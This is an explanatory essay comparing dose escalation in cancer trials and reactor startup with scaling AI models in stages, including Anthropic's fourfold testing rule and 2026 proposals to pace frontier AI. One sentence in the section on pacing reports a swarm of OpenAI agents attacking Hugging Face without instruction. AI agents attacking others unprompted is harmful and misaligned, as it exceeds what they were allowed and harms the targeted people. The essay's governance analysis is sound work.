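# Dose escalation in drug trials and reactor power ascension as models for scaling AI in stages

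## What staged escalation means for a drug, a reactor and an AI model

Staged escalation is a way of approaching a danger when nobody knows exactly where it begins. Those in charge raise a hazardous quantity by a limited amount, wait, measure, and raise it again only if the results meet conditions they wrote down beforehand. Doctors work this way when they first give a new drug to people, as do engineers when they bring a new nuclear reactor up to full power. In staged scaling, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) would likewise raise the capability of their models in limited steps, taking each step only after evidence from the previous one.

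### From a first dose to repeated doses

A company first tests a new drug on animals to find the doses at which harm appears. It uses those results to choose a starting dose for humans that should be well below any harmful dose. A national regulator (the Food and Drug Administration in the United States) and an independent ethics committee review the plan before anyone takes the drug.

The first trial usually begins with single ascending doses. The investigators recruit a cohort, a small group assigned to the same dose level. A cohort often has eight people, of whom perhaps six receive the drug and two a placebo. Each person takes one dose and stays in the clinic while staff track blood pressure, heart rhythm, blood chemistry and the concentration of the drug in the blood. A committee reviews the data, and if it finds nothing worrying, a new cohort takes a larger dose.

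In the next stage, called multiple ascending doses, participants take the drug repeatedly, often daily for a week or two, and the dose again rises from cohort to cohort. Single-dose results are not enough to predict the effects of repeated doses, because a drug that the body clears slowly accumulates. If the body removes half of the drug present every h hours and a participant takes a dose every T hours, the peak amount in the body levels off at 1/(1 − 2^(−T/h)) times the first peak. For a drug taken daily, that is twice the first peak if the half-life is one day and nearly five times if it is three days. A dose that is harmless when taken once may therefore be harmful when taken daily for two weeks.

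Trials in healthy volunteers normally stop well short of serious harm. Cancer trials look for the highest tolerable dose, because many cancer drugs are toxic at useful doses and the participants are patients who may benefit. The protocol defines a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), a side effect severe enough to count against further escalation, and sets a target for the share of patients who have one. The maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is the highest dose whose DLT rate stays at or below that target. If the target is 30 percent, and doses of 10, 20 and 40 milligrams would cause DLTs in 5, 18 and 45 percent of patients, the MTD among them is 20 milligrams. Investigators can't observe these true rates, so they estimate them from a handful of patients at each dose, and some of the rules they use for choosing the next dose are much better than others.

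### From fuel loading to full power

A reactor makes heat by fission, in which a neutron splits a heavy nucleus and releases energy and more neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The chain reaction dies away when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1. Criticality is the state in which k equals 1 and the reaction sustains itself, and it is the normal state of a power plant running steadily.

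Startup begins with k safely below 1. Workers load the fuel while control rods, which absorb neutrons, suppress the reaction and instruments count the neutrons. The explainer *Reactor Criticality*, from the Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government research centre, divides the rest of startup into three stages. Operators withdraw the rods until the reactor reaches criticality at almost no power, then warm it up at low power, and finally bring it to its rated output. INL describes the first stage as one without coolant. That is true of some test reactors but not of ordinary water-cooled power plants, which need the water to slow neutrons and sustain the chain reaction.

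Small steps work in a reactor partly because some neutrons are released late. Most neutrons appear at the instant of fission, and if all of them did, one generation of the chain reaction might last about a ten-thousandth of a second. With k at 1.001, power would then grow more than 20,000-fold in one second, far too fast for any operator to control. But a fraction of a percent of the neutrons emerge seconds or minutes later, from the decay of fission products. As long as k stays low enough that the reaction needs these delayed neutrons, they stretch the average generation to about a tenth of a second, and the same k raises power by roughly one percent a second.

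After first criticality, the crew checks at low power that the core behaves as the designers calculated. They then raise power in steps, stopping for tests at set levels called plateaus. Some plateaus are also hold points, which nobody may pass until a named person or body agrees. If a reading goes outside its limits, operators or automatic systems can scram the reactor, which means driving the control rods in quickly to shut down the chain reaction. INL gives several examples of this pattern, including the EBR-II reactor in Idaho, where operators ran low-energy tests in the mid-1960s before going higher.

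### From pretraining to release

The developer of a large AI model first decides how much computation to use. In pretraining, software adjusts a neural network's billions of weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous collection. Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. They can resume from a checkpoint after a hardware failure or return to an earlier version of the model, and testers can use checkpoints to examine the model before it is finished.

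Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. An RL run can make a model much more capable without changing its size, so the amount of computation used in pretraining is a poor guide to how large a step the developer has taken.

Staff, and sometimes outside testers, then evaluate the model for dangerous abilities, such as in hacking or biology. They compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. Meanwhile, employees start using the model inside the company, including for AI research, and often give it access to the company's code and computers. The developer releases the model to the public last. It can later withdraw access that it sells over the internet,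 but it cannot recall weights that it has published.

The order is looser than in a drug trial. Testers may examine checkpoints during training, internal use can begin before evaluation ends, and a developer may train a released model further with RL and release it again.

### The parts the three have in common

Five parts of the drug and reactor procedures have some counterpart in AI development. The right-hand column below illustrates how they might carry over. Nobody appears to have published a step-by-step transfer of either procedure to AI scaling.

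| Part | Drug trial | Reactor startup | AI model (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increment: the size of one step up | Rise in dose between cohorts | Rise in power between plateaus | Added pretraining or RL |
| Observation window: the time allowed for harm to show itself before the next step | Days or weeks after dosing | Time at a plateau | A wait for tests before the next training run, or before use in AI research |
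| Stopping rule: a condition, written beforehand, that halts escalation | Too many DLTs in a cohort | A reading outside its limits | A capability threshold reached without the matching safeguards |
| Authorizing body: whoever must agree to the next step | Regulator, ethics committee, safety committee | Nuclear regulator, plant management | Mostly the developer itself |
| Way back | Lower dose, or none, and treatment | Lower power, or a scram | An earlier checkpoint, or withdrawn access |

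In all three cases, people control one thing but worry about another. Reactor operators move control rods and worry about heat, and their instruments measure power continuously. Investigators choose a dose and worry about injury. They can measure the drug in the blood within hours, but an injury may take longer to appear. AI developers choose an amount of training and worry about what the model can and will do. They know the amount of training exactly, but they have to infer the model's capabilities and behavior from a sample of tests. Capability also has no agreed unit, so a ten percent rise in it has no definite meaning. The comparison is weakest here, because increments, thresholds and stopping rules all require a measurement.

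### What staged scaling would be for

The case for pacing AI in this way starts from how fast it is developing. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They warned that automated AI research might push capabilities beyond human understanding or control, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing that research (text reprinted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They did not ask for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

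Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in every leading company, setting common limits among companies in democracies, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

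Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers. Similarly, doctors in a drug trial learn almost nothing about toxicity from a cohort on a dose too small to have any effect, however long they watch the patients. Extra time helps when there is something to observe, and Amodei says today's models give researchers that.

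By November, Amodei had turned part of this into something like an observation window. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves AI. The proposed wait is 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days, though Amodei said it could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

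A waiting period alone is not staged escalation, because it ends whether or not anyone has learned anything. A drug trial committee that sees too many dose-limiting toxicities does not raise the dose just because the waiting period is over. Amodei has suggested something closer to staged escalation. *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, in NDTV Profit, describes a "checkpoint system" in which a model that reaches a capability threshold could not advance without evidence of specific safety properties. (Checkpoint here means a gate, which a reactor engineer would call a hold point, and not a saved copy of a model.) Some critics reject the premise. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wants a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, and Common Dreams quotes safety experts who say that Amodei's proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances. Staged scaling assumes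 that some further steps are acceptable if the evidence is good, so it has little to offer someone who thinks the next step could be fatal.

### Earlier comparisons with nuclear technology and clinical trials

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI governance from the nuclear field. Many of them concern weapons and diplomacy, with topics such as the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the failed Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, deterrence, and an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. A smaller, newer group looks at the regulation of nuclear power alongside that of aviation, medicines and finance. Recommendations in this group include a single oversight body, incident reporting, liability rules based on the nuclear model, and a requirement that developers show that risks stay below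 limits set in advance.

That last duty comes closest to staged escalation, but it is a standard of proof and doesn't specify how far a developer may go in one step or how long it must then wait. None of the works Hatz describes borrows the sequence operators follow to start a reactor. They compare institutions, treaties and duties, but don't cover the rules for taking a step.

Hatz cites critics of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, who object that AI is a general-purpose technology while a nuclear weapon is a narrow one, that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead the work, that experts disagree about the risks, and that the field moves fast and unpredictably. Hatz replies that a comparison can still supply concepts, warnings and bolder ideas even when it cannot supply a template. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, grants that the weapons analogy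 rightly draws attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to single individuals. She adds that the harm from AI comes later and less directly, when people misuse released models on a large scale.

Not all of these objections apply to step rules. Difficulty of detection is a serious problem for a treaty, but a company that escalates its own model knows what it is training. Generality is a bigger problem, because animal studies give investigators some idea of which organs to watch in a cohort, while testers of a general-purpose model have a much longer and vaguer list of things to check. Speed is also a problem, because it shortens any observation window that competitors will tolerate.

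Clinical trials have attracted less attention. *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us* (Begoli, Bridges and colleagues, 2021) proposed four phases for testing AI tools that defend computer networks. Experts would examine a tool's design and run small tests, try it on a larger set of malicious and harmless software in a controlled setting, test it at scale under realistic conditions, and then monitor it after deployment, with the option of a recall. The team, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had already tested commercial products along similar lines, in one case against 100,000 files, but had not yet completed a pilot in a working network.

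Begoli and colleagues' phases match those of real drug trials only loosely. A real Phase 1 trial mainly tests whether people can tolerate a drug, while their Phase 1 is meant to answer "Will it work?" More important for AI scaling, the tool's power stays the same from the first phase to the last. The tests grow larger and more realistic, as they do when a drug company moves from a small trial to a large one at a dose it has already chosen.

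## How dose-escalation trials choose the next dose

After every cohort in a cancer trial, investigators count the patients who had a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) and use a rule to decide whether to raise, repeat or lower the dose. The rule that most trials use is about half a century old and uses only the results at the current dose. Statisticians have since developed rules that pool the results from all doses, but have had limited success getting doctors to adopt them.

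### The 3+3 rule

Three patients take the first dose. If none has a DLT, the next three take the dose above it. If one has a DLT, three more patients take the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of those three has a DLT. If two or more patients at one dose have a DLT, whether out of three or six, escalation stops and the dose below becomes the MTD. Many protocols require results from six patients at that lower dose, so investigators may have to treat three more people at it.

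How often the trial moves up depends on p, the true DLT rate at the current dose. If patients' outcomes are independent, three in a row avoid a DLT with probability (1 − p)^3. Exactly one of the three has a DLT with probability 3p(1 − p)^2, and the trial then moves up only if the next three avoid one. Altogether:

P(move up) = (1 − p)^3 + 3p(1 − p)^2 × (1 − p)^3

| True DLT rate at the current dose | Chance of moving to a higher dose |
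|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

Investigators who set a target rate of dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) often choose one between 20 and 35 percent, according to *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019). At a dose with a true DLT rate of 30 percent, the 3+3 rule moves to a higher dose about half the time. At a dose with a true rate of 50 percent, it still does so in about one trial in six.

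The rule also stops some trials too early. Suppose each of the first five doses has a DLT rate of 10 percent, which most cancer doctors would accept. The chance of getting past all five is 0.906^5, or about 61 percent, so nearly four trials in ten would stop at one of them.

Both errors occur in the earlier example of three doses with true DLT rates of 5, 18 and 45 percent, where the middle dose, 20 milligrams, is the MTD. If investigators accept a dose only after treating six patients at it and seeing at most one DLT, the 3+3 rule selects 20 milligrams in about 57 percent of trials, 40 milligrams in 12 percent, and 10 milligrams or no dose in the remaining 31 percent.

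Wheeler and colleagues attribute the rule's faults to two omissions. Investigators who use the rule never state a target DLT rate, so the dose they select may have a rate far from any they would have chosen. They also ignore results from earlier cohorts at other doses.

### How little a clean cohort proves

A small cohort with no DLTs does not rule out a high DLT rate. The highest true rate that still leaves a 5 percent chance of seeing no DLTs among n patients satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This upper bound is 63 percent for three patients and 39 percent for six. Investigators would need nine patients without a DLT to bring it below 30 percent, and 29 to bring it below 10 percent. The 3+3 rule allows escalation after one DLT in six patients, a result that is compatible by the same standard with a true rate as high as 58 percent.

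The safety of an early cohort therefore depends mostly on safeguards such as animal data, a low starting dose and a limit on the size of each step, rather than on the previous cohort's result. The same arithmetic applies to any small batch of independent tests, including tests of AI models.

### How far to go in one step

The 3+3 rule determines when to raise the dose but not by how much. Investigators normally list the doses before the trial begins, most often using the modified Fibonacci sequence. In the original Fibonacci sequence (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on), each number is the sum of the two before it, and the ratio between neighbours settles at about 1.61. The modified version raises the dose by 100, 67 and 50 percent, and then by 33 percent at every later step. The increases are therefore largest while the dose is probably harmless and smaller as it approaches levels that may be harmful.

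In practice, the name "modified Fibonacci" covers many different schemes. Penel and Kramar (2012), in *What does a modified-Fibonacci dose-escalation actually correspond to?*, compared the doses in 81 cancer trials that claimed to follow the sequence. The median increases were 100, 50 and then roughly 33 percent, a little more cautious than the sequence. But 13 of the trials had at least one step more than 50 percent larger than the sequence allows. Penel and Kramar would like researchers to drop the term and report the doses instead.

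Shrinking steps require many patients when the starting dose turns out to be much too low. The twelfth dose in the modified sequence is 49 times the first, and a trial that puts three patients on each dose treats 33 people before anyone receives it. Doubling the dose each time passes that level at the seventh dose. The 3+3 rule judges doses one at a time, so every additional dose is another chance for one unlucky cohort to end the trial. Small steps are safer for the next patient, but a trial that takes many of them tends to stop at too low a dose.

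Accelerated titration is meant to make escalation faster again. Simon, Freidlin and colleagues, in *Accelerated Titration Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials in Oncology* (1997), wanted to treat fewer patients at doses too low to help them. In the version that Penel and Kramar describe, the dose doubles until one patient has a dose-limiting toxicity or two have moderate side effects that may come from the drug. After that, it rises by 40 percent at a time. The early cohorts have one patient each, and the trial switches to cohorts of three once side effects appear. The design therefore uses moderate side effects as a warning that the dangerous range is near, whereas the 3+3 rule counts only severe ones.

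### Letting every patient count

In 1990 John O'Quigley, Margaret Pepe and Lloyd Fisher proposed the continual reassessment method (CRM), which uses the results from all doses to estimate the DLT rate at each one. O'Quigley and Zohar (2006), in *Experimental designs for phase I and phase I/II dose-finding studies*, call this a design with memory. The aim is to treat as many patients as possible at or near the MTD, because lower doses probably give patients too little of the drug and higher doses give them too much.

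The investigators begin by choosing a target and writing down their best guess of the DLT rate at every dose. They then adopt a formula that can bend the whole set of guesses up or down together. In the commonly used power model, the true rate at a dose is

p = s^a

where s is the guess for that dose and a is one unknown number shared by all the doses. If a = 1, the guesses were right. If a is below 1, the drug is more toxic than expected at every dose, and if a is above 1 it is less toxic. Each patient's result shifts the estimate of a, and with it the estimate for every dose, including doses that nobody has yet taken.

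As an example of one update, suppose the guesses are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 at doses 2, 3 and 4, and the target is 0.30. For simplicity, assume that a can only be 0.5, 1 or 2, and that the investigators think these values equally likely. Three patients take dose 3 and one has a DLT.

If a = 0.5, the true rate at dose 3 is 0.20^0.5, or 0.447. The probability that one particular patient has a DLT and the other two do not is then 0.447 × 0.553², or 0.137. The same calculation gives 0.128 for a = 1 and 0.037 for a = 2. Dividing each number by their total, 0.302, gives updated probabilities of 0.45 for a = 0.5, 0.42 for a = 1 and 0.12 for a = 2, so the investigators now think the drug is unlikely to be milder than they guessed.

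The new estimate for a dose is the average of its three possible rates, weighted by those probabilities. For dose 3 it is 0.45 × 0.447 + 0.42 × 0.20 + 0.12 × 0.04, or about 0.29. The estimates for doses 2 and 4 are 0.19 and 0.39. Dose 3 is closest to the target, so the next cohort receives it again. Investigators can work out the other possible results before the cohort has even started:

| DLTs among three patients at dose 3 | Estimate at dose 2 | Estimate at dose 3 | Estimate at dose 4 | Next cohort |
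|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.21 | Dose 4 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.39 | Dose 3 again |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.49 | Dose 2 |

Real trials let a take any positive value and use a computer to do the averaging. Wheeler and colleagues recommend drawing up tables like this one for several cohorts ahead, so that doctors can see whether the design could lead to a decision they find alarming.

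The pure method would sometimes skip a dose that nobody had tried. If the example had a fifth dose with an initial toxicity guess of 0.45, its estimate after a cohort with no toxicity at dose 3 would be 0.33, which is closer to the target than dose 4's 0.21. The method would then send the next patients straight from dose 3 to dose 5.

This happened in a trial of the leukaemia drug semi-synthetic homoharringtonine, which Wheeler and colleagues recount. The investigators planned five doses from 0.5 to 6 milligrams per square metre of body surface a day, with a target DLT rate of 33 percent. After three patients took the lowest dose without a DLT, the model recommended the highest, a twelvefold jump. The investigators refused and gave 3 milligrams instead, where one patient in three had a DLT. They then gave 5 milligrams, where four of 12 patients had DLTs, matching the target rate. The model's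 final choice of MTD, 5 milligrams, looks sound, but its recommendation after the first cohort depended almost entirely on the guesses, because three patients at a tiny dose provided very little information about a large one.

Trial designers now usually add restrictions. They start below the dose they believe to be the MTD, forbid skipping an untested dose, and never raise the dose immediately after a patient has a DLT. A committee can also overrule the model. The rule against skipping doses is especially important for any staged process because it limits how far people can follow an estimate beyond what they have directly observed.

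### Limiting the risk of overdose

The plain CRM treats an estimate slightly above the target toxicity rate as no worse than one equally far below it. Investigators using escalation with overdose control (EWOC) instead set a limit, often 25 percent, on the probability that the next dose is above the MTD, and choose the highest dose within that limit.

In the example, one DLT in three patients left a probability of 0.45 that a = 0.5. If so, dose 3 has a true DLT rate of 0.447, far above the target of 0.30. The CRM still keeps dose 3 because its average estimated rate is 0.29. EWOC with a 25 percent limit rules it out, because the probability that its rate exceeds the target is 0.45. EWOC also rules out dose 2, whose rate would be 0.32 if a = 0.5. With only three possible values of a, the response is cruder than it would be in a real trial, but the methods do differ in this way. The CRM uses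 the average estimated rate, whereas EWOC limits the chance of exceeding the target.

The Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN) is simpler to run. Investigators compare the observed DLT rate at the current dose with two boundaries calculated before the trial. For a target of 0.30, they raise the dose if the observed rate is 0.236 or less, lower it if the rate is 0.359 or more, and otherwise repeat the same dose.

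The boundaries come from asking which true rate fits the observations best. The designers name a rate that is clearly too low, by default 0.6 times the target (here 0.18), and one that is clearly too high, by default 1.4 times the target (0.42). The lower boundary is the observed rate that fits 0.18 and 0.30 equally well:

ln(0.82/0.70) / ln((0.30 × 0.82)/(0.18 × 0.70)) = 0.236

The same calculation with 0.30 and 0.42 gives 0.359. After three patients, BOIN and the 3+3 rule both raise the dose if there were no DLTs, repeat it after one, and lower it after two. Two DLTs in six patients would end a 3+3 escalation, but in a BOIN trial the next cohort takes the same dose because the rate, 0.33, is below 0.359. BOIN therefore gathers more evidence around the target rate.

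### Evidence on which rule works better

*Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*, a guide to adaptive trials, reports an overwhelming consensus among statisticians that 3+3 is not the best available design. The evidence comes mainly from simulation, because nobody learns the true DLT rates in a real trial. Researchers simulate thousands of trials of an imaginary drug with known DLT rates and count how often each rule finds the right dose. Wheeler and colleagues cite a series of such studies in which the CRM chose the correct MTD more often than 3+3 and treated more patients at doses close to it. The CRM can still choose the wrong dose, and they give choosing the correct one half the time as an example of a planning goal for a CRM trial.

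*Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* (Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues, 2015) simulated 1,000 trials of each design in each of nine scenarios, which differed in the position of the true maximum tolerated dose (MTD) and the frequency of moderate side effects. Escalation with overdose control (EWOC) trials always had 30 patients, while some accelerated titration trials ended after five and others ran past 50. In all nine scenarios, EWOC gave a larger share of patients a dose within 15 percent of the true MTD. The target rate of dose-limiting toxicity was 33 percent, but three of the six versions of accelerated titration produced a rate of nearly 50 percent in one group of scenarios.

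That last figure comes from simulated trials that started at the MTD itself. The first patient was assumed to come through safely, so the second received between 1.7 and 2 times the MTD. The EWOC trials started at the bottom of the range, so much of the difference in safety reflects the other trials' bad starting dose. The main results also used simulated patients whose toxicity followed the type of curve that EWOC assumes, though the team tried four other curves. Rogatko is one of EWOC's inventors, and the study grew out of a dispute with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had turned down his group's plan to use the method.

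Real trials can show how much time and how many patients a design uses at low doses, though they can't settle which design is better. In a trial of the cancer drug rViscumin, investigators started at 10 nanograms per kilogram, one percent of the highest dose that dogs tolerated. They gave each new dose to a single patient until the first dose-limiting toxicity, then switched to the continual reassessment method. The final maximum tolerated dose was 5,600 nanograms per kilogram, 560 times the starting dose. Wheeler and colleagues calculate that a 3+3 trial would have treated at least 36 patients below that dose, while the actual trial treated 37 patients in total.

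Even so, the estimated DLT rate at the chosen dose was 16 percent, with a confidence interval from 6 to 44 percent, which includes rates that no one on the team would have accepted. The choice of dose also depended on a judgment call. The first DLT appeared in patient 11. After patient 26 also had one, the safety committee decided that patient 11's should not have counted, because it had cleared up the same day, and raised the dose for the next patient. The committee may well have been right, but a formula for choosing doses can't protect a trial from changes to the definition of harm partway through.

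### Why 3+3 stayed in use

Wheeler and colleagues report that only 20 of 1,235 early-stage trials published between 1991 and 2006 used a model-based design, compared with 92 of 1,712 between 2008 and 2014. Li, Zhou and Yan (2024) found in *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* that about 74 percent of cancer trials from 2020 to 2022 still used the 3+3 rule, down from 88 percent in an earlier review, and about 10 percent used model-based designs.

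Simplicity explains much of why the vast majority of trials kept rules such as 3+3. Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, suspect that it may be the only reason. A doctor can explain 3+3 to a patient or an ethics committee in a minute, and nobody has to refit a model between cohorts. Model-based designs need a specialist statistician and months of preparation, and Wages and Petroni (2018), in *A web tool for designing and conducting phase I trials*, point out that they lacked convenient software until recently. Many doctors regard the models as black boxes, and some fear that they could not override a recommendation, although trial committees do so.

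Regulators have also made dose escalation more cautious. When Rogatko's group submitted its EWOC protocol in 2012, the FDA asked for the exact amount of drug at each dose level. The group could not supply these amounts in advance because EWOC calculates each dose from the latest results. The FDA also set limits that applied whatever dose the model recommended. No increase could more than double the dose, and after the first moderate side effect, no increase could exceed 50 percent. If a third or more of the patients at a dose had DLTs, the dose could not rise at all. The group protested that the FDA had approved similar protocols before. Still, a regulator can enforce such limits even if it cannot check the model's assumptions, and limits like these would have blocked the twelvefold jump in the leukaemia trial.

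Another, less visible reason is probably that teams seldom learn when 3+3 has led them to the wrong dose. If a drug later fails because the dose was too low, people blame the drug rather than the rule.

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *TrialDesignBench* that the FDA recognised BOIN as fit for its purpose in 2021, and that its 2026 guidance gave wider recognition to Bayesian designs, which include BOIN and EWOC. Li and colleagues report that BOIN and similar designs clearly outperform 3+3 in simulations and do about as well as fully model-based designs. Investigators work out the boundaries for BOIN and similar designs in advance, so the whole rule fits on one page.

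### Whether harm always rises with dose

All of these rules depend on the assumption, called monotonicity, that a higher dose is at least as likely to cause harm as a lower one. It lets investigators in a CRM trial use results from patients on one dose to estimate the risk of another. For example, DLTs at dose 3 count against dose 4 only if dose 4 cannot be safer. The 3+3 rule also depends on monotonicity, because investigators who find one dose too toxic never test higher doses.

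Brock, Homer and colleagues tested the assumption on published results in *Is more better?* (2021). They collected 115 papers on cancer trials from 2008 to 2014 that reported outcomes at each dose, and extracted 155 sets of DLT results and 93 sets of tumour responses. They fitted each set with a flexible S-shaped curve that could rise, fall or stay level, then compared the fitted probability at the highest dose with that at the lowest.

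For harm, the assumption held up well. The DLT rate rose with dose in most sets and in every class of treatment, though it was occasionally flat or fell slightly. Brock and colleagues warn that the escalation rules may exaggerate the pattern. A trial raises the dose until patients have DLTs and then stops or goes back down, so the highest dose in its records is often the highest because patients had DLTs at it. The sets were also small, with a median of four dose levels. The evidence supports the assumption as a general tendency, but it may not hold for a particular drug.

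Some dose combinations cannot be ranked. If one cohort takes 10 milligrams of drug A with 20 of drug B, and another takes 20 of A with 10 of B, neither has clearly taken the higher dose. Brock and colleagues had to split such trials into separate sequences to analyse them. A developer who gives one AI model more pretraining and another more reinforcement learning has the same trouble telling which was the larger step.

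Changes in the tumour response rate between the lowest and highest doses, by contrast, clustered around zero, and even chemotherapy showed little sign of working better at higher doses. Higher doses might still lengthen survival, since tumour response is only a short-term measure, but too few papers reported survival by dose to tell.

Doctors adopted the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) for chemotherapy, which damages tumours and healthy tissue alike, so side effects were a rough sign that the drug was working. That reasoning is weaker for many newer drugs, which act on a specific target. Once they have saturated it, a larger dose may only add side effects. Large trials of the antibody pembrolizumab found nearly the same survival at 2 and 10 milligrams per kilogram. Amgen's researchers took the lung cancer drug sotorasib up to 960 milligrams and judged it tolerable. The FDA approved that dose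 in 2021 but ordered the company to compare it with 240 milligrams, according to Precision Oncology News' *FDA Guiding Industry to Optimize Cancer Drug Dosing in Precision Oncology Era*.

The same year, the FDA began Project Optimus to move companies away from automatically choosing the MTD. The initiative encourages them to randomly assign patients to several tolerable doses and compare both benefit and harm. Escalation then establishes how high a dose investigators can safely give, and they need separate evidence that a dose that high is worthwhile.

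## How large a step in AI scaling should be

AI developers must choose how to measure a step before they can say how large it should be, because capability has no standard unit like the milligram. They could use training compute, effective compute, the length of reinforcement learning (RL), the inference budget or measured capability, but each leaves something out.

### What plays the part of the dose

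Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest to count. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains that governments like it because developers know the planned compute before training starts. Outsiders can also check the claim, since large runs need conspicuous amounts of hardware and electricity. Governments would rather base rules on what a model can do, but people often learn that only after training or even after release. Compute also has some predictive value. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes scaling laws, which let developers use compute and data to forecast roughly how well a model will predict text.

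A count of operations misses improvements in how developers use them. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI in the United States, points out that by late 2023 Mistral-7B, with 7 billion weights, outperformed Gopher, the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. The number of weights isn't the same as compute, but smaller models generally need less compute.

Effective compute is meant to correct for this. If a new method gets the same result from half the operations, a run that uses the method with twice as many operations counts as a fourfold increase. But the correction comes from comparing the scores of models trained with and without the method, so it depends on which scores are chosen. A method might double efficiency at predicting text but raise efficiency at breaking into computers by far more, or not at all. Effective compute is therefore partly a measure of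 capability, and a developer who uses a method at full scale for the first time can only estimate it in advance.

The length of an RL run is a worse measure, because the same amount of training can teach different things. A week spent rewarding a model for polite answers may use as much compute as a week spent rewarding it for successful break-ins. A developer who treated RL as the dose would also have to record the tasks and the grader, as a doctor records the name of the drug along with the milligrams.

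The inference budget is the computation a model uses while it answers. Reasoning models work through long chains of intermediate steps, and a developer or customer can often lengthen the chain without further training. Doing so after release is like raising a drug's dose after the trial has ended. Caputo warns that laws based on training compute will miss the resulting gains. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and he doubts that the Act's wording can be read to cover reasoning.

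Measured capability is closest to what people worry about, but nobody can measure it until the step is over, and the result depends on the testers' skill. In its log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its earlier evaluations left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. *Certified Safe* notes that the discovery of step-by-step prompting immediately improved every sufficiently capable model. A developer that measured the dose by test scores would have recorded a large step then, without any new training.

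Drug investigators have a milder version of this problem. They choose a dose in milligrams, but the same dose can produce different blood concentrations in different people, and the concentration is often the better guide to the effect, so they measure that too. An AI developer could plan each step in effective compute and then measure capability before deciding on the next. It would need both, because it has to set the size of a run before there is a new model to test, and compute isn't a direct measure of what that model has learned.

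### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic adopted a rule of roughly this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards its models would need as they became more dangerous. The company committed to testing for the next level of dangerous capability after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months. The three-month limit was meant to catch improvements in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and in the tools that models use. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 called for new tests after a doubling of effective compute, and Google DeepMind's of May 2024 aimed for one round of tests per sixfold rise.

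Anthropic combined the fourfold interval between tests with a sixfold buffer. It meant to design its tests so that a model would fail them while still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. If the dangerous level were 60 units, a model at just under 10 units would pass, and the developer could scale to just under 40 before testing again. The model would then fail, still a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. If the buffer were smaller than the interval, a developer could pass a test and cross the dangerous level before the next one.

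*Certified Safe* reported in 2024 that training compute had been growing more than fourfold a year and that algorithms were improving about as quickly. If so, effective compute across the industry was growing about sixteenfold a year, or fourfold every six months, so the three-month limit would usually have come first.

Within a single large run, the multiple matters more. If the last tested model used one unit and the new run will use 16, the rule requires tests at 4 and 16 units, so three quarters of the run's compute comes after the first test. Hillebrandt proposed in 2023 that developers test more often as training proceeds, which would shorten that last stretch. The steps of the modified Fibonacci sequence shrink for the same reason. For example, tests at 4, 8, 11.3 and 16 units would cut the longest untested stretch from 12 units to under 5, but would require four rounds of tests instead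 of two.

Testing is slow, and Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days after its original three-month deadline. It said the delay had let its teams get better results. The next version of its policy, in October 2024, required a full assessment when a model became notably more capable than the last one assessed. That meant either a gain on automated tests equivalent to a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Anthropic said it had lengthened the period to avoid rushed testing. It also conceded that in one area it had not designed its evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. It had relied on rough predictions instead, and considered the risk small as long as capabilities improved smoothly with scale.

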